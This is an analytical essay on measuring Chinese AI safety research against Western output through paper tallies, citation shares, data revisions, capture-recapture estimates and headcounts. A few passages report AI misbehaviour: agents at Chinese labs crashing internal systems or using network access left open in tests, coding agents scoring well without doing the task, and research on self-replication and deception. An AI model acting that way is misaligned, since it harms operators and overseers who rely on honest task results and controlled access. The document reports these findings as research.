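Leaving out the new hub would barely change a count of papers at first, because its researchers already had work to present on the day it opened. But it would remove one of the few Chinese bodies set up specifically for AI safety from a count of organizations. The size of each error below also depends on what someone is counting.

### Why Western tallies undercount Chinese work

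ETO's figures leave out research published only in Chinese. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which extends those figures to the end of 2023, also warns that some articles lack information about their authors' countries. A Chinese paper can therefore be in the database without counting toward China's total.

If Chinese researchers publish a tenth of their safety papers only in Chinese, the real number is about 11% higher than an English-only count, and if they publish half only in Chinese, it is double that count. For technical work on large models, the share is probably near a tenth. All eight Chinese papers that Labenz named and could link to have English titles, and the researchers evidently want foreign colleagues to read them. Policy studies, standards research and conventional cybersecurity have more readers among Chinese officials and engineers, so more of that work is probably published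 only in Chinese. An English-only count therefore misses a larger share of the work under a broad definition of safety than under a narrow one.

Other lists start from papers the compiler already knows. A common method is to gather a few hundred from forums, reading lists and colleagues, then add papers that cite several of them. This finds work by the many Chinese authors who follow Western research closely. For example, the opening paragraph of R²AI, a 2025 paper whose last author is Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, cites a Western research agenda on AI with guaranteed safety. The method is more likely to miss Chinese papers that build mainly on other Chinese papers, which makes Chinese research look more derivative than it is. Labenz's impression that nearly every Chinese paper has an American counterpart may have a similar weakness, since he picked titles partly to illustrate the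 resemblance.

Lists of people compiled this way probably miss far more. One Chinese professor with many safety papers told Labenz that he and his colleagues did not read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that American safety researchers have discussed at length, or compare their estimates of the probability of catastrophe over lunch. Someone looking for safety researchers on the forums where Americans do both would not find him. *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, from the American nonprofit Safe AI Forum, similarly says that people discussing international coordination often have an incomplete or outdated picture of Chinese work. Safe AI Forum has a reason to stress this gap, since it publishes the bulletin to fill it, but its explanation is plausible: the sources are in Chinese, many agencies share responsibility for regulation, and there is more material than any one organization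 can follow.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes work harder to count even when Chinese institutions write in English. Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes a meeting of leading scientists in Oxfordshire. The series moved to Beijing the following March, and an article on the institute's website, *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), calls that meeting the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue".

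Institutions' names change too. That second page credits the meeting to the "Institute of Wisdom", evidently the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory known in Chinese as Zhiyuan. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) calls the laboratory the "Beijing Zhiyuan Artificial Intelligence Research Institute" and its new safety-testing platform a "big model security platform". A search for BAAI's usual English name together with "AI safety" could miss both pages.

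China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes has a similar problem. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but its Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A literal translation would therefore call it a research network instead of an association and put development before safety.

This problem affects research papers less, because machine-learning researchers everywhere share terms such as "jailbreak" and "interpretability". But a title search for "safety" would still miss seven of the nine Chinese works that Labenz named, including *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* and *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*. He compares one of the nine with two American papers on confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model, and the search would miss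 both of those too. It would thus undercount both countries' papers badly, but it might not distort the ratio between them.

Some results never become papers, so a database of academic articles leaves them out. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark on WeChat, a messaging app where Chinese organizations also publish articles. According to ChinAI, the 2026 round follows a similar pattern. Companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicizes the results.

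Conference talks can be just as hard to trace. The ninth work on Labenz's list, presented at an event held around the World AI Conference, was a proposal to confine hazardous abilities to particular "experts", or specialized components of a model, so that a developer could switch them off. Searches of preprints and the general web, using both Chinese and English phrases, found no trace of it, according to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution. A paper may still appear, in which case a tally would count the work late rather than miss it. One untraceable work in nine suggests that tallies lose a modest share of research papers this way, but nine is a tiny sample, and Labenz saw the talk only because he was in Shanghai.

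A tally can also miss published material that is later taken down, unless someone has saved a copy. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the Chinese developer Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and directed readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings.

Companies publish other safety results in the technical reports for new models, where a search by title or subject won't find them. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls these reports one of the few sources on incidents at Chinese laboratories. The incidents include AI agents crashing internal systems or using network access that their test environment had left open. In a June paper on how to reward coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team concludes that agents will inevitably find ways to score well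 without doing the task as intended. Many safety researchers would want to read the paper, though its subject is how to train better coding agents.

There are probably few such reports to add. According to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025), an account of Concordia AI's 2025 edition, nine of 13 leading Chinese developers had published technical reports, and three of those nine had given specific safety results. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 model releases, only nine of which had them at or before launch. SemiAnalysis did not count companies' general claims to have tested their models. If none of the 31 results were in Concordia AI's database of over 700 papers, adding them all would raise the total by about 4%.

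The last cause is that few of the Chinese institutions doing safety research describe themselves as safety organizations. ChinaTalk points out that none of the largest state-backed ones, including BAAI and CAICT, works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest and accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, but it also develops its own language models. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, lists important safety work by the lab but notes that safety is not its stated focus.

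A Western directory that admitted only dedicated safety organizations would therefore leave out Shanghai AI Lab's papers, about 70 of the 700, and nearly all of those from universities. CnAISDA would qualify because of its name, but ChinaTalk describes it as a network of people already employed by Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and other institutions. Four months after CnAISDA launched, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted how little had been publicly reported about it. Using such a directory to count Chinese organizations would be misleading, because it would leave out most of the important ones and include one with hardly any staff of its own.

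### Errors in the other direction

A tally can also be too high, most obviously when it counts political censorship as safety research. When the advocacy group Human Rights in China asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping or explain what happened in China on June 4, 1989, the model avoided answering. A benchmark that rewarded refusals on sensitive subjects would score these evasions as safe behavior, along with refusals to explain how to make a nerve agent.

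Concordia AI's rules exclude pure content control, so the error in its total should be small, but it could be large in a count based on a Chinese keyword. For papers that mix safety research with content control, a reader can take out the political test questions and check whether the paper still has a result. A paper on blocking weapons instructions would still have one, but a paper that tested its method only on forbidden political topics would not.

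Repetition is harder to judge. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI recorded over 40 Chinese safety evaluations, many of which probably covered similar questions about similar harms. If all 40 were papers and half added nothing new, the repetitive ones would make up 20 of the roughly 270 papers then in the database, or about 7%. That is a guess at the upper end, since some of the evaluations may not have been papers.

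Counting two papers on similar subjects is reasonable if they make different contributions. For example, one pair on Labenz's list deals with models that control robots. The first paper describes attacks that make such models fail, and the second, about six months later, proposes a defense. Two benchmarks are near-duplicates if they test for the same harms and rank the same models in nearly the same order, which someone could check from their published results. According to IAPS, Shanghai AI Lab's testing platform, OpenCompass, includes benchmarks that other groups created, such as TruthfulQA, so counting everything on the platform as Chinese work would inflate the total.

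Researchers also have career reasons to publish a lot. Labenz found that Chinese safety work comes mostly from universities, whose staff follow conventional academic careers, while much American safety work comes from nonprofits. A nonprofit researcher may put three months of work into one blog post, while a doctoral student may split the same amount of work into two papers, in which case the same effort would produce more papers in China. But American universities reward publication in much the same way, so this bias affects the comparison only to the extent that American safety work happens outside universities.

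ETO found Chinese-affiliated authors on 18% of the most-cited safety articles, compared with 12% of all safety articles. This is some evidence that Chinese safety papers are not mostly low-value papers that inflate the count. Some of the difference may arise because databases probably record affiliations more completely for well-known papers.

Authors who work abroad for Chinese companies, such as ByteDance's team in the United States, cause a smaller error. A comparison would count their papers twice if it took its Chinese figure from a count by company ownership and its American figure from a count by location. The effect on China's total is probably slight because companies write a minority of Chinese safety papers and only some of their researchers live abroad. Recording both the employer's home country and the country where the author works would let readers count either way.

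### Checking a tally against known papers

The simplest way to measure these omissions is to take Chinese safety papers found independently of the tally and check what share of them it contains. That share is the tally's coverage. If a Western database includes 60 out of 100 such papers, its coverage is about 60%, give or take roughly 10 percentage points.

Researchers can combine that result with a check for papers that don't belong. Suppose the database lists 300 Chinese safety papers, and readers judge that 80% of a random sample are about safety. That leaves 240 genuine papers. If those are 60% of all Chinese safety papers, the total is 240 ÷ 0.6, or 400. The original count of 300 was too low, even though one in five of the listed papers didn't belong. Allowing for the margin on coverage, the total could be anywhere from about 340 to 480.

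Eight of the nine works on Labenz's list have web links in the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution. The ninth, which nobody could find online, is the only one he is known to have come across at an event. The open web therefore covers 89% of the list, but with so few works the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 98%. The sample also favors papers that are easy to find, because Labenz read out the titles just after describing Concordia AI's website, which collects papers that are already public.

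The same nine can't test the ETO figures that end in 2023, because the oldest dates from December 2024. A fair test would use the papers Concordia AI listed from April to December 2023. At its average of about seven a month, there should be around 63, few enough to look up individually. It would be safer to match them by preprint number where possible, because titles change between versions and names appear in different orders. Zhou Bowen, for example, signs his English papers as Bowen Zhou.

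Reviews of the field need a different version of the test because reviewers select a few papers from thousands, so even an unbiased review would cite only a small share of Chinese papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a good one to test because Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to it. If a review with that connection overlooked Chinese work, others would probably do worse.

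Labenz's comparisons could be extended to test whether the reviewers cite Chinese papers less often than comparable Western ones. He pairs the Chinese paper on self-replication with work by the American group Palisade Research, and a Chinese benchmark for deception with work by Apollo Research in London. Someone could assemble many such pairs and set aside those where the review cites both papers or neither. In the remaining pairs, unbiased reviewers would choose the Western paper about half the time. With 20 of these pairs, they would choose it 15 or more times by chance about 2% of the time. With only four pairs, even choosing the Western paper in all four would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The papers in each pair should also be of similar age, since reviewers often cite whichever came first.

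Comparing successive editions of a tally is an easier check, because it shows how many older papers the compilers found later. ZDNet Korea reports that Concordia AI's 2025 edition gave an average of 11 papers a month for the year before the one it covered. The 2024 edition implied about ten, so this check also suggests that few papers were added later.

Anyone comparing countries should run these tests on both countries' tallies. Labenz compared Concordia AI's 50 to 60 Chinese papers a month with an estimate of 50 to a few hundred for the English-speaking world, which he got by asking chatbots. If one figure includes nearly all the relevant papers and the other only half, his conclusion that the gap is "multiple higher, not order of magnitude" could be wrong.

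### Estimating the total from two lists

The known-paper test requires a trusted sample of papers. Without one, researchers can estimate the total number of papers from how much two imperfect lists overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose one list has 120 Chinese safety papers, another has 80, and 40 papers are on both. The first list contains half of the second. If it also contains half of all the papers in existence, there must be about 240. Chapman's formula makes a small correction to this reasoning, which otherwise tends to give too high an answer when the lists are short:

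N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of papers on both. With these figures, N is 121 × 81 ÷ 41 − 1, or about 238. Together the lists contain 160 different papers, so they have missed about 78. The usual margin of error is about 41 either way, which puts N between roughly 197 and 279.

The calculation assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition, and that being on one list doesn't make a paper more likely to be on the other. The table gives invented cases in which an assumption holds or fails. The true totals are rounded.

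| Case | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 120 | 80 | 40 | 238 | 240 |
| Both use the same English-language sources | 120 | 80 | 40 | 238 | 400 |
| Both favor well-known papers | 110 | 110 | 67 | 180 | 400 |
| The compiler overlooks ten matches | 120 | 80 | 30 | 315 | 240 |
| The lists include 30 papers that are not about safety | 120 | 80 | 40 | 238 | 174 |

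In the second case there are 400 Chinese papers, but only 240 appear in the English-language databases and forums that both compilers searched, so neither could list the other 160. The overlap is the same as it would be if those 160 papers did not exist, so the formula estimates the number of papers that English-language sources contain. Longer lists wouldn't help. If both compilers found all 240, the formula would give 240 and appear to show that nothing was missing.

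The estimate can be too low even when every paper could get onto either list. In the third case, 100 well-known papers each have an 80% chance of appearing on each list, while 300 obscure ones have a 10% chance. The two lists overlap heavily because both contain most of the well-known papers, and this overlap lowers the estimate, making the lists look nearly complete. Two compilers who read the same newsletters would produce this result without copying from each other.

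The errors in the last two cases raise the estimate instead. If the compiler does not notice that ten papers appear on both lists under different titles, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises to 315. In the final row, 20 papers on the first list and 10 on the second are about something else, such as political filtering, and none of the 30 is on both lists. Without them the estimate would be 174. Someone using this method should therefore read the papers and remove any that are off topic before calculating.

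A better pair of lists would come from different kinds of sources. Concordia AI's database could be one, and another compiler could build the second, without consulting the first, from Chinese conference programs, laboratories' WeChat accounts and Chinese-language journals. Safe AI Forum's bulletin, which follows primary Chinese sources and covers technical safety papers, might be a starting point for the second list, provided its writers do not take many of their papers from Concordia AI.

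The lists can also be too different. If one contained only papers in English and the other only papers in Chinese, they would have none in common, and lists of 120 and 80 would give an absurd estimate of 9,800. At least one compiler has to search in both languages, with roughly the same chance of finding each paper. Chinese speakers in Beijing are better placed to do that than anyone working from English-language forums. They would still miss private company tests and unrecorded talks, so even a careful estimate is best treated as a minimum for the work Chinese researchers have done.

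## Turning papers into national shares

Most comparisons between countries assign papers according to the employers that authors list on them. In Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes figures from ETO and CSET, a paper counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each.

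A paper counts toward the country of the author's employer at the time, regardless of the author's nationality. A Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore adds to the American count, and the papers a professor wrote at Tsinghua stay in China's total after she moves to Oxford. The Emerging Technology Observatory's wording has sometimes hidden this. *The state of global AI safety research*, which it published in 2024, gives figures for "American authors" and "Chinese authors", while the 2025 update uses the more accurate "Chinese-affiliated authors".

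The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) finds the country of an author's employer by looking up the employer's name in ROR, a public registry of research organizations. If the name isn't there, a model tries to identify the country, and if that fails, ETO leaves it blank. According to its documentation, 28% of the organizations in its collection have no country, and 21% of the articles have no author data. The collection holds over 280 million articles from every field, so the gaps for AI safety could be larger or smaller.

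Subsidiaries and territories cause smaller problems. ETO does not link branches to their parent organizations, so a paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory might count for China or the United States, depending on how its authors wrote the laboratory's name. Hong Kong has its own country code and may appear separately from China in ETO's data, but Concordia AI counts it as part of China.

### Whole and fractional counting

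ETO uses whole counting, which gives every country on a joint paper full credit. Fractional counting divides one credit among the countries in proportion to their authors. Three invented papers, each with four authors, illustrate the difference.

| Paper | Authors' employers | US, whole | China, whole | US, fractional | China, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 Chinese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
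| B | 3 US, 1 Chinese | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | 4 US | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Under whole counting, the United States and China tie, each contributing to 67% of the papers. Those shares add up to more than 100% because paper B counts once for each country. Fractional counting gives the United States 58% and China 42%. Whole counting is better for measuring how many papers a country contributed to, and fractional counting is better for estimating how much of the work its researchers did.

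Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, calls fractional counting the gold standard. But it gives every author equal credit, and authors rarely contribute equally. The result also depends on whether credit is divided among authors, institutions or countries, all of which Hung mentions. If paper B's credit is split equally between the two countries, they tie again at 1.5 each. Hung also acknowledges that fractional counting does not fully solve the problem of authors with jobs in two countries.

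Whole counting also makes it unsafe to add national figures together. A paper by a German and a French author counts once for each country, so adding national figures to get a European total would count it twice. Our World in Data calculates its regional totals for AI research from country figures, so those totals probably include some double counting.

For safety research, switching to fractional counting would probably raise the ratio of American to Chinese articles slightly. ETO's latest whole counts are 11,829 American articles and 6,772 Chinese ones, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. If 1,500 of these were joint papers with equal numbers of American and Chinese authors, each country would lose 750 credits. This would be a larger share of China's total, so the ratio would rise to 1.84. The ratio would fall only if Chinese institutions supplied more than about 64% of the authors on joint papers.

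Anyone can do the recount properly using the safety labels that the Emerging Technology Observatory publishes for articles in OpenAlex, an open database that also lists authors and their institutions. A researcher would select the articles labeled as AI safety, look up the country of each author's institution and divide the credit among the countries. According to CSET, the labels cover English-language works published after 2009.

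### Why the American share fell

ETO has released three sets of figures on safety research, each covering six years. "Top-cited" articles are the most-cited 10% of each year's safety articles.

| Released | Period | Safety articles | US | China | Europe | US, top-cited | China, top-cited | Europe, top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% | 20% | 15% |
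| April 2025 | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | Not listed | 30% | 16% | Not listed |

The first two rows come from ETO's written analyses and the third from its Research Almanac, an online dashboard. The total of 56,000 is calculated from the Almanac's national counts and percentages.

The American share seems to have halved in two years. New research alone could hardly have caused this, because the periods the releases cover overlap heavily. The percentages work out to about 12,000 American articles in the first release, 13,500 in the second and 11,829 in the third. China had about 3,600, 5,400 and 6,772.

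The world total rose by 15,000 articles between the first two releases. The United States gained about 1,500, China 1,800 and Europe 2,400, which leaves at least 9,300 from other countries or with no recorded country. Most of the 9,300 probably had no recorded country, because India, the largest producer outside those three, has only 2,327 articles in the whole of the latest period. The second release added 2023, a year in which ETO reported an especially big jump in safety research. ETO warns in its documentation that data for the latest two years may be incomplete.

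The latest figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory show the same gap. The ten leading countries' counts add up to only 56% of all safety articles, even with joint papers counted more than once. Japan, in tenth place, has 931 articles. Accounting for the rest would take at least 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan, and there are not that many. At a guess, a fifth or more of the articles have no country listed. They still count toward the total, which lowers every country's share. If a quarter had no country listed, the United States' share would rise from 21% of all articles to 28% of those with a known country, and China's from 12% to 16%.

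The fall from 30% to 21%, by contrast, comes mainly from changes to the older data. The American count fell by about 1,700, even though the new period replaced 2018 with 2024. American output in the latest data grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, and at that rate the swap should have added about 1,100 articles. The count is therefore about a fifth lower than it would have been if the older data had stayed the same.

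*Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) in October 2025, describes a new system for identifying authors' employers. The system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but ETO warned that correcting old errors had lowered some counts. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and with it about 7% of publications. It found that this loss was fairly even across regions, so the loss could explain about a third of the American shortfall. Corrected affiliations most likely explain the rest. By the same calculation, China's count is only about 6% lower than expected, and the loss of Web of Science alone could explain that.

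The safety classifier is a less likely cause, since ETO's log of major changes includes no replacement of it. However, an article must first be classified as AI research, and ETO has updated the model that does this.

Some of the decline is still real. In the latest release, Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, against 66% for the United States. If both grew at a steady annual rate, the United States went from about 1,500 articles to 2,500 and China from about 460 to 2,100. The American lead would then have shrunk from 3.3:1 in 2019 to about 1.2:1 in 2024. If each country instead added its own fixed number of articles each year, the 2024 ratio would be 1.3:1. The six-year ratio of 1.75:1 therefore describes neither 2019 nor 2024 well.

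Extending those growth rates back to 2017 gives a ratio of about 2.6 for 2017–2022 in the current data, whereas ETO's published shares imply 3.3. Chinese growth would then account for a little over half of the fall from 3.3 to 1.75, and revisions to the data for the rest. Hung suggests that American AI publications in general have grown slowly partly because researchers have moved from universities to companies, where their work is less likely to reach the databases.

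The safest comparisons are between two countries in the same release. Missing affiliations lower both counts, but the ratio stays the same if both fall by the same proportion. Growth rates within one release are also usable, with caution about the latest two years. The difference between shares from two releases mixes changes in research with changes in the data.

Figures from other compilers need the same care. Hung puts China's share of all AI publications at nearly 36% in 2025, while ETO puts it at 25% for 2019–2024. Hung covers a later year and uses fractional counting. His national percentages also add up to 100%, so papers with no assigned country don't lower them.

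### Safety as a part of each country's AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has found in every release that China has a smaller share of AI safety research than of AI research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives China 25% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and the United States 18%, almost the reverse of their positions in safety. ETO's latest figures allow a closer comparison because they use the same data and cover the same years.

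| 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 261,681 | 459,932 |
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Safety as a share of the country's AI articles | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Growth in AI articles | 35% | 119% |
| Growth in safety articles | 66% | 365% |

American institutions therefore devoted about three times as large a share of their AI articles to safety as Chinese institutions did. But China is catching up, because its safety articles grew faster than its AI articles overall, and safety's share slightly more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. Concordia AI's monthly counts could not show whether Chinese researchers were giving safety more of their attention, but ETO's figures show that they were, under its broad definition of safety.

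China's share is also low in some other AI subjects. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives China 15% of articles on AI in medicine and the United States 21%, which is close to the split in safety. In research on autonomy, such as self-driving technology, China has 19% and the United States 18%. Chinese researchers publish especially heavily on computer vision, which raises their AI total but adds little to their output in most other subjects.

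ETO's inclusion of research on unwanted bias also favors the United States. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of AI bias research, found 389 papers with American authors, 79 with British authors and 60 with Chinese authors, an American lead over China of 6.5 to 1. If a fifth of ETO's American safety articles were about bias and the same ratio held, excluding bias research would reduce the American lead in safety from 1.75 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. *Whose fairness?* also found that the Chinese contribution leaned toward technical and generative AI, with only 1.5% of the papers on general fairness.

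ETO includes only articles with English titles or abstracts, which weakens some claims more than others. Its data directly support the claim that safety makes up a smaller share of China's English-language AI research than of America's.

Extending the claim to all Chinese AI research requires an assumption about the papers published only in Chinese. Suppose there were as many of these as there were Chinese AI papers in English. For safety to make up 4.5% of the combined total, matching the American share, about 7.6% of the Chinese-only papers would have to be on safety, five times the rate in China's English papers. Policy and cybersecurity papers are probably more common in Chinese-language journals, but ETO's definition would exclude many of them. So China's share is very likely still lower than the American share when both languages are counted, though the gap may be narrower than in the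 English figures.

The claim that China produces less safety research than the United States is weaker. Over 2019–2024, China would match the American total if about 43% of its safety papers were missing from the count, which seems high. For 2024 alone, the figure is only 15%, based on the estimates above. That many could easily be missing, because ETO's sources omit many Chinese journals, including some with English abstracts. ETO says its collection covered Chinese journals better before it and other foreign organizations lost access to them.

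### Comparing citations

Citations are the usual way to measure the influence of a country's papers. American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations each, and Chinese ones average 35.5. Part of that difference arises because Chinese output grew faster, so the average Chinese article is about half a year newer and has had less time to collect citations. A few very highly cited papers can also raise an average a great deal.

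Counting articles in the top-cited tenth avoids both problems, because ETO ranks each article against others from the same year and a famous paper counts only once. The two countries have almost equal shares of their safety articles in the top tenth, with 1,643 American articles (13.9%) and 916 Chinese ones (13.5%). The United States has more top-cited articles mainly because it has more safety articles overall. The first two releases also give similar rates, with China slightly ahead.

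Both rates are above 10% partly because well-known papers have better records of their authors' employers. The ten leading countries account for about 72% of the top-cited safety articles, compared with 56% of all safety articles. Comparing a country's share of top-cited papers with its share of all papers therefore makes nearly every country look stronger than it is.

Other biases favor the United States. Researchers tend to cite people they know, which helps the larger American community, and ETO misses citations from Chinese journals it can't access. Joint American and Chinese papers favor China, because they count in full for both countries and international papers tend to attract more citations. If many of China's 916 top-cited articles had American co-authors, much of the near-equality would be due to joint work. Separating joint papers from purely Chinese ones would show how much,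 and ETO's open labels make this possible.

The subjects of the cited papers also matter. ETO's 2024 analysis found prominent groups of papers on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. A paper on explaining a model's decisions may get hundreds of citations from medical researchers who use its method on scans. Such citations show that the paper was useful, but they are weak evidence of a country's influence on the safety of the most advanced models.

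Tsinghua University now has more top-cited safety articles than any other institution, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. But Carnegie Mellon's articles average more than twice as many citations, so the ranking depends on whether one counts the articles or their citations.

China has moved ahead of the United States in AI research as a whole. In ETO's analysis of 2017–2022, the United States had 36% of top-cited AI articles and China had 31%. In its figures for 2019–2024, the United States had 24% and China had 33%. These two releases have the same problem of revised data, but other sources agree on the direction. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, allows three years for citations to accumulate and finds that China had overtaken the United States by 2022. According to AI News's report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, China had 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers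 in 2021 and 41 in 2024. So safety is an exception to China's general lead in AI research, at least in the years ETO covers.

### Labenz's estimate

ETO's figures stop at 2024. For 2026, the only comparison so far is Labenz's on The Cognitive Revolution, which compares Concordia AI's count with the chatbots' estimate of 50 to a few hundred papers a month. If "a few hundred" means 300, the English-speaking world could be producing anywhere from slightly fewer papers than China to six times as many. Even that range is more precise than the evidence supports. The chatbots' estimate came with a warning that it depended on what Labenz wanted to count, and there is no list of papers to check it against.

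The larger problem is that sources define safety research differently, which can greatly change the count. Concordia AI counts only frontier safety papers, and nobody knows what the chatbots included. Concordia AI found 18 Chinese papers a month in 2024, while ETO's data imply about 180 for the same year. Dividing ETO's roughly 210 American papers a month by Concordia AI's 18 would suggest that the United States produced nearly 12 times as much safety research as China, but the ratio is about 1.2 when both figures come from ETO.

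Labenz's range also covers either the United States or the whole English-speaking world, which would add at least Britain, Canada and Australia. A joint paper from Beijing and London could then count toward both China's share and the English-speaking world's.

A researcher could get a better ratio for frontier safety by applying the same rules to both countries. ETO's open dataset labels AI safety and large language models separately, so the researcher could select the articles with both labels and count them by country. This would remove most of the work on fairness in lending and on self-driving cars, and leave a set much closer to Concordia AI's. The researcher could then check whether the labels were equally accurate for both countries by having a sample from each read blind.

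## Counting researchers and funding

Measuring effort directly means counting researchers and money, and the public records of both are much thinner than those of papers.

### One laboratory, four headcounts

Most headcounts either add up full-time equivalents (FTEs) or count everyone who has written a safety paper. In an FTE count, two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. Both methods work poorly for university laboratories.

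A professor might have 12 doctoral students and five projects of equal size, one of which is on safety. Two students work on the safety project full time, four others each give it a tenth of their time, and the professor gives it a fifth of hers. The project then uses 2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.6 full-time equivalents (FTEs), but the resulting paper has all seven people as authors.

| Way of counting | Result |
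|---|---|
| Staff of dedicated safety organizations | 0 |
| Full-time equivalents | 2.6 |
| Everyone who signed a safety paper | 7 |
| Everyone in a laboratory that does safety research | 13 |

FTEs come closest to measuring effort, but laboratories don't publish how their members divide their time, so the compiler has to guess. The guess also depends on the definition of safety. If the professor decides that another project, on making AI agents reliable, is half about safety, her laboratory's count rises from 2.6 FTEs to 3.9, even though everyone's work stays the same.

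Counting authors avoids that guess, but it gives a student who spent two weeks preparing data the same weight as one who spent the whole year on the project. The count also grows as students rotate through the project. If the other six students work on it the next year, all 13 people will have co-authored a safety paper within two years, while the effort is still 2.6 FTEs.

### Published headcounts

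A public headcount from September 2025 put the whole AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), up from about 400 in 2022. The 2025 total included 620 FTEs in technical research and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler searched for safety organizations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

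The technical list has about 70 entries, and only one is a Chinese group, Yang Yaodong's at Peking University. Its 10 FTEs make up 1.6% of the technical total. Shanghai AI Lab is not on the list. By contrast, Concordia AI's 2026 report identified 28 key research groups in China, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

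The non-technical list includes four Chinese organizations with 35 FTEs, or 7% of the total. Ten of the 35 are at CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and the people counted there probably have their main jobs at other institutions.

The figures for Western organizations are rough too. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 technical FTEs, while a researcher there put the number at about 18. It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25, though a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to advanced AI. The nonprofit Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Some of these errors offset each other in the world total, but nothing offsets the missing Chinese laboratories. The headcount is a reasonable estimate of how many people work at safety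 organizations known to English speakers, but it is not a sound basis for calculating China's share.

### A range for China

There is no defensible headcount of Chinese safety researchers. Paper counts give some idea of how many there could be, but only with assumptions about the authors.

Concordia AI counted about 36 frontier safety papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, as EconoTimes reports. If output rose steadily between those months, the average was about 46 or 47 a month, or roughly 560 a year. The number of FTEs is then:

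papers a year × authors per paper ÷ papers per author × share of working time spent on safety

The first three terms give the number of different people who wrote a safety paper that year. All the values below are assumptions except the 560 papers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Authors per paper | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Safety papers per author in the year | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
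| Different authors | 930 | 1,680 | 2,990 |
| Share of time spent on safety | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| FTEs | 140 | 420 | 1,100 |

The imaginary laboratory has the highest share of time, 37%, because its seven authors did 2.6 FTEs of work. The low case implies that an average paper takes three months of one person's time, and the high case implies about two years. Both are believable for some papers. A student can finish a paper on a new chatbot attack in three months, while a large benchmark with many contributors could easily take two years of work in total.

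The range is so wide that it supports only modest claims. It suggests China has hundreds of FTEs in frontier safety research, far more than the 10 on the technical list. It can't show whether China has more or fewer than the 620 FTEs in that headcount, because the headcount leaves out many Western academics who do safety research at ordinary universities. A fair comparison would apply the same calculation to American papers.

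Better data could quickly narrow the range. The papers name their authors, so anyone with Concordia AI's database could replace the assumptions about authors per paper and papers per author with real values. They could also remove authors at foreign institutions, whom the table includes. The share of time would then be the only unknown, and a survey of a few dozen laboratories could estimate it. Without that estimate, even perfect author data would leave the top of the range about two and a half times the bottom.

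The calculation also misses people who don't publish. ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, has formed an Alignment and Preparedness team and is recruiting 10 researchers for it, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Chinese developers rarely give such a number. But these posts are vacancies, and some are in San Jose, California. A national headcount can't include them until they are filled, and whoever compiles it will then have to decide which country to count the California staff in.

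### Why independent groups have so little money

In an October 2026 ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino says he thinks there would be more Chinese safety researchers if someone paid them. While living in Beijing, he met talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full time. But their options in China are underfunded doctoral study or one of a handful of jobs, and graduates are expected to find conventional work eventually. The same people could have well-paid careers in San Francisco, Washington or London.

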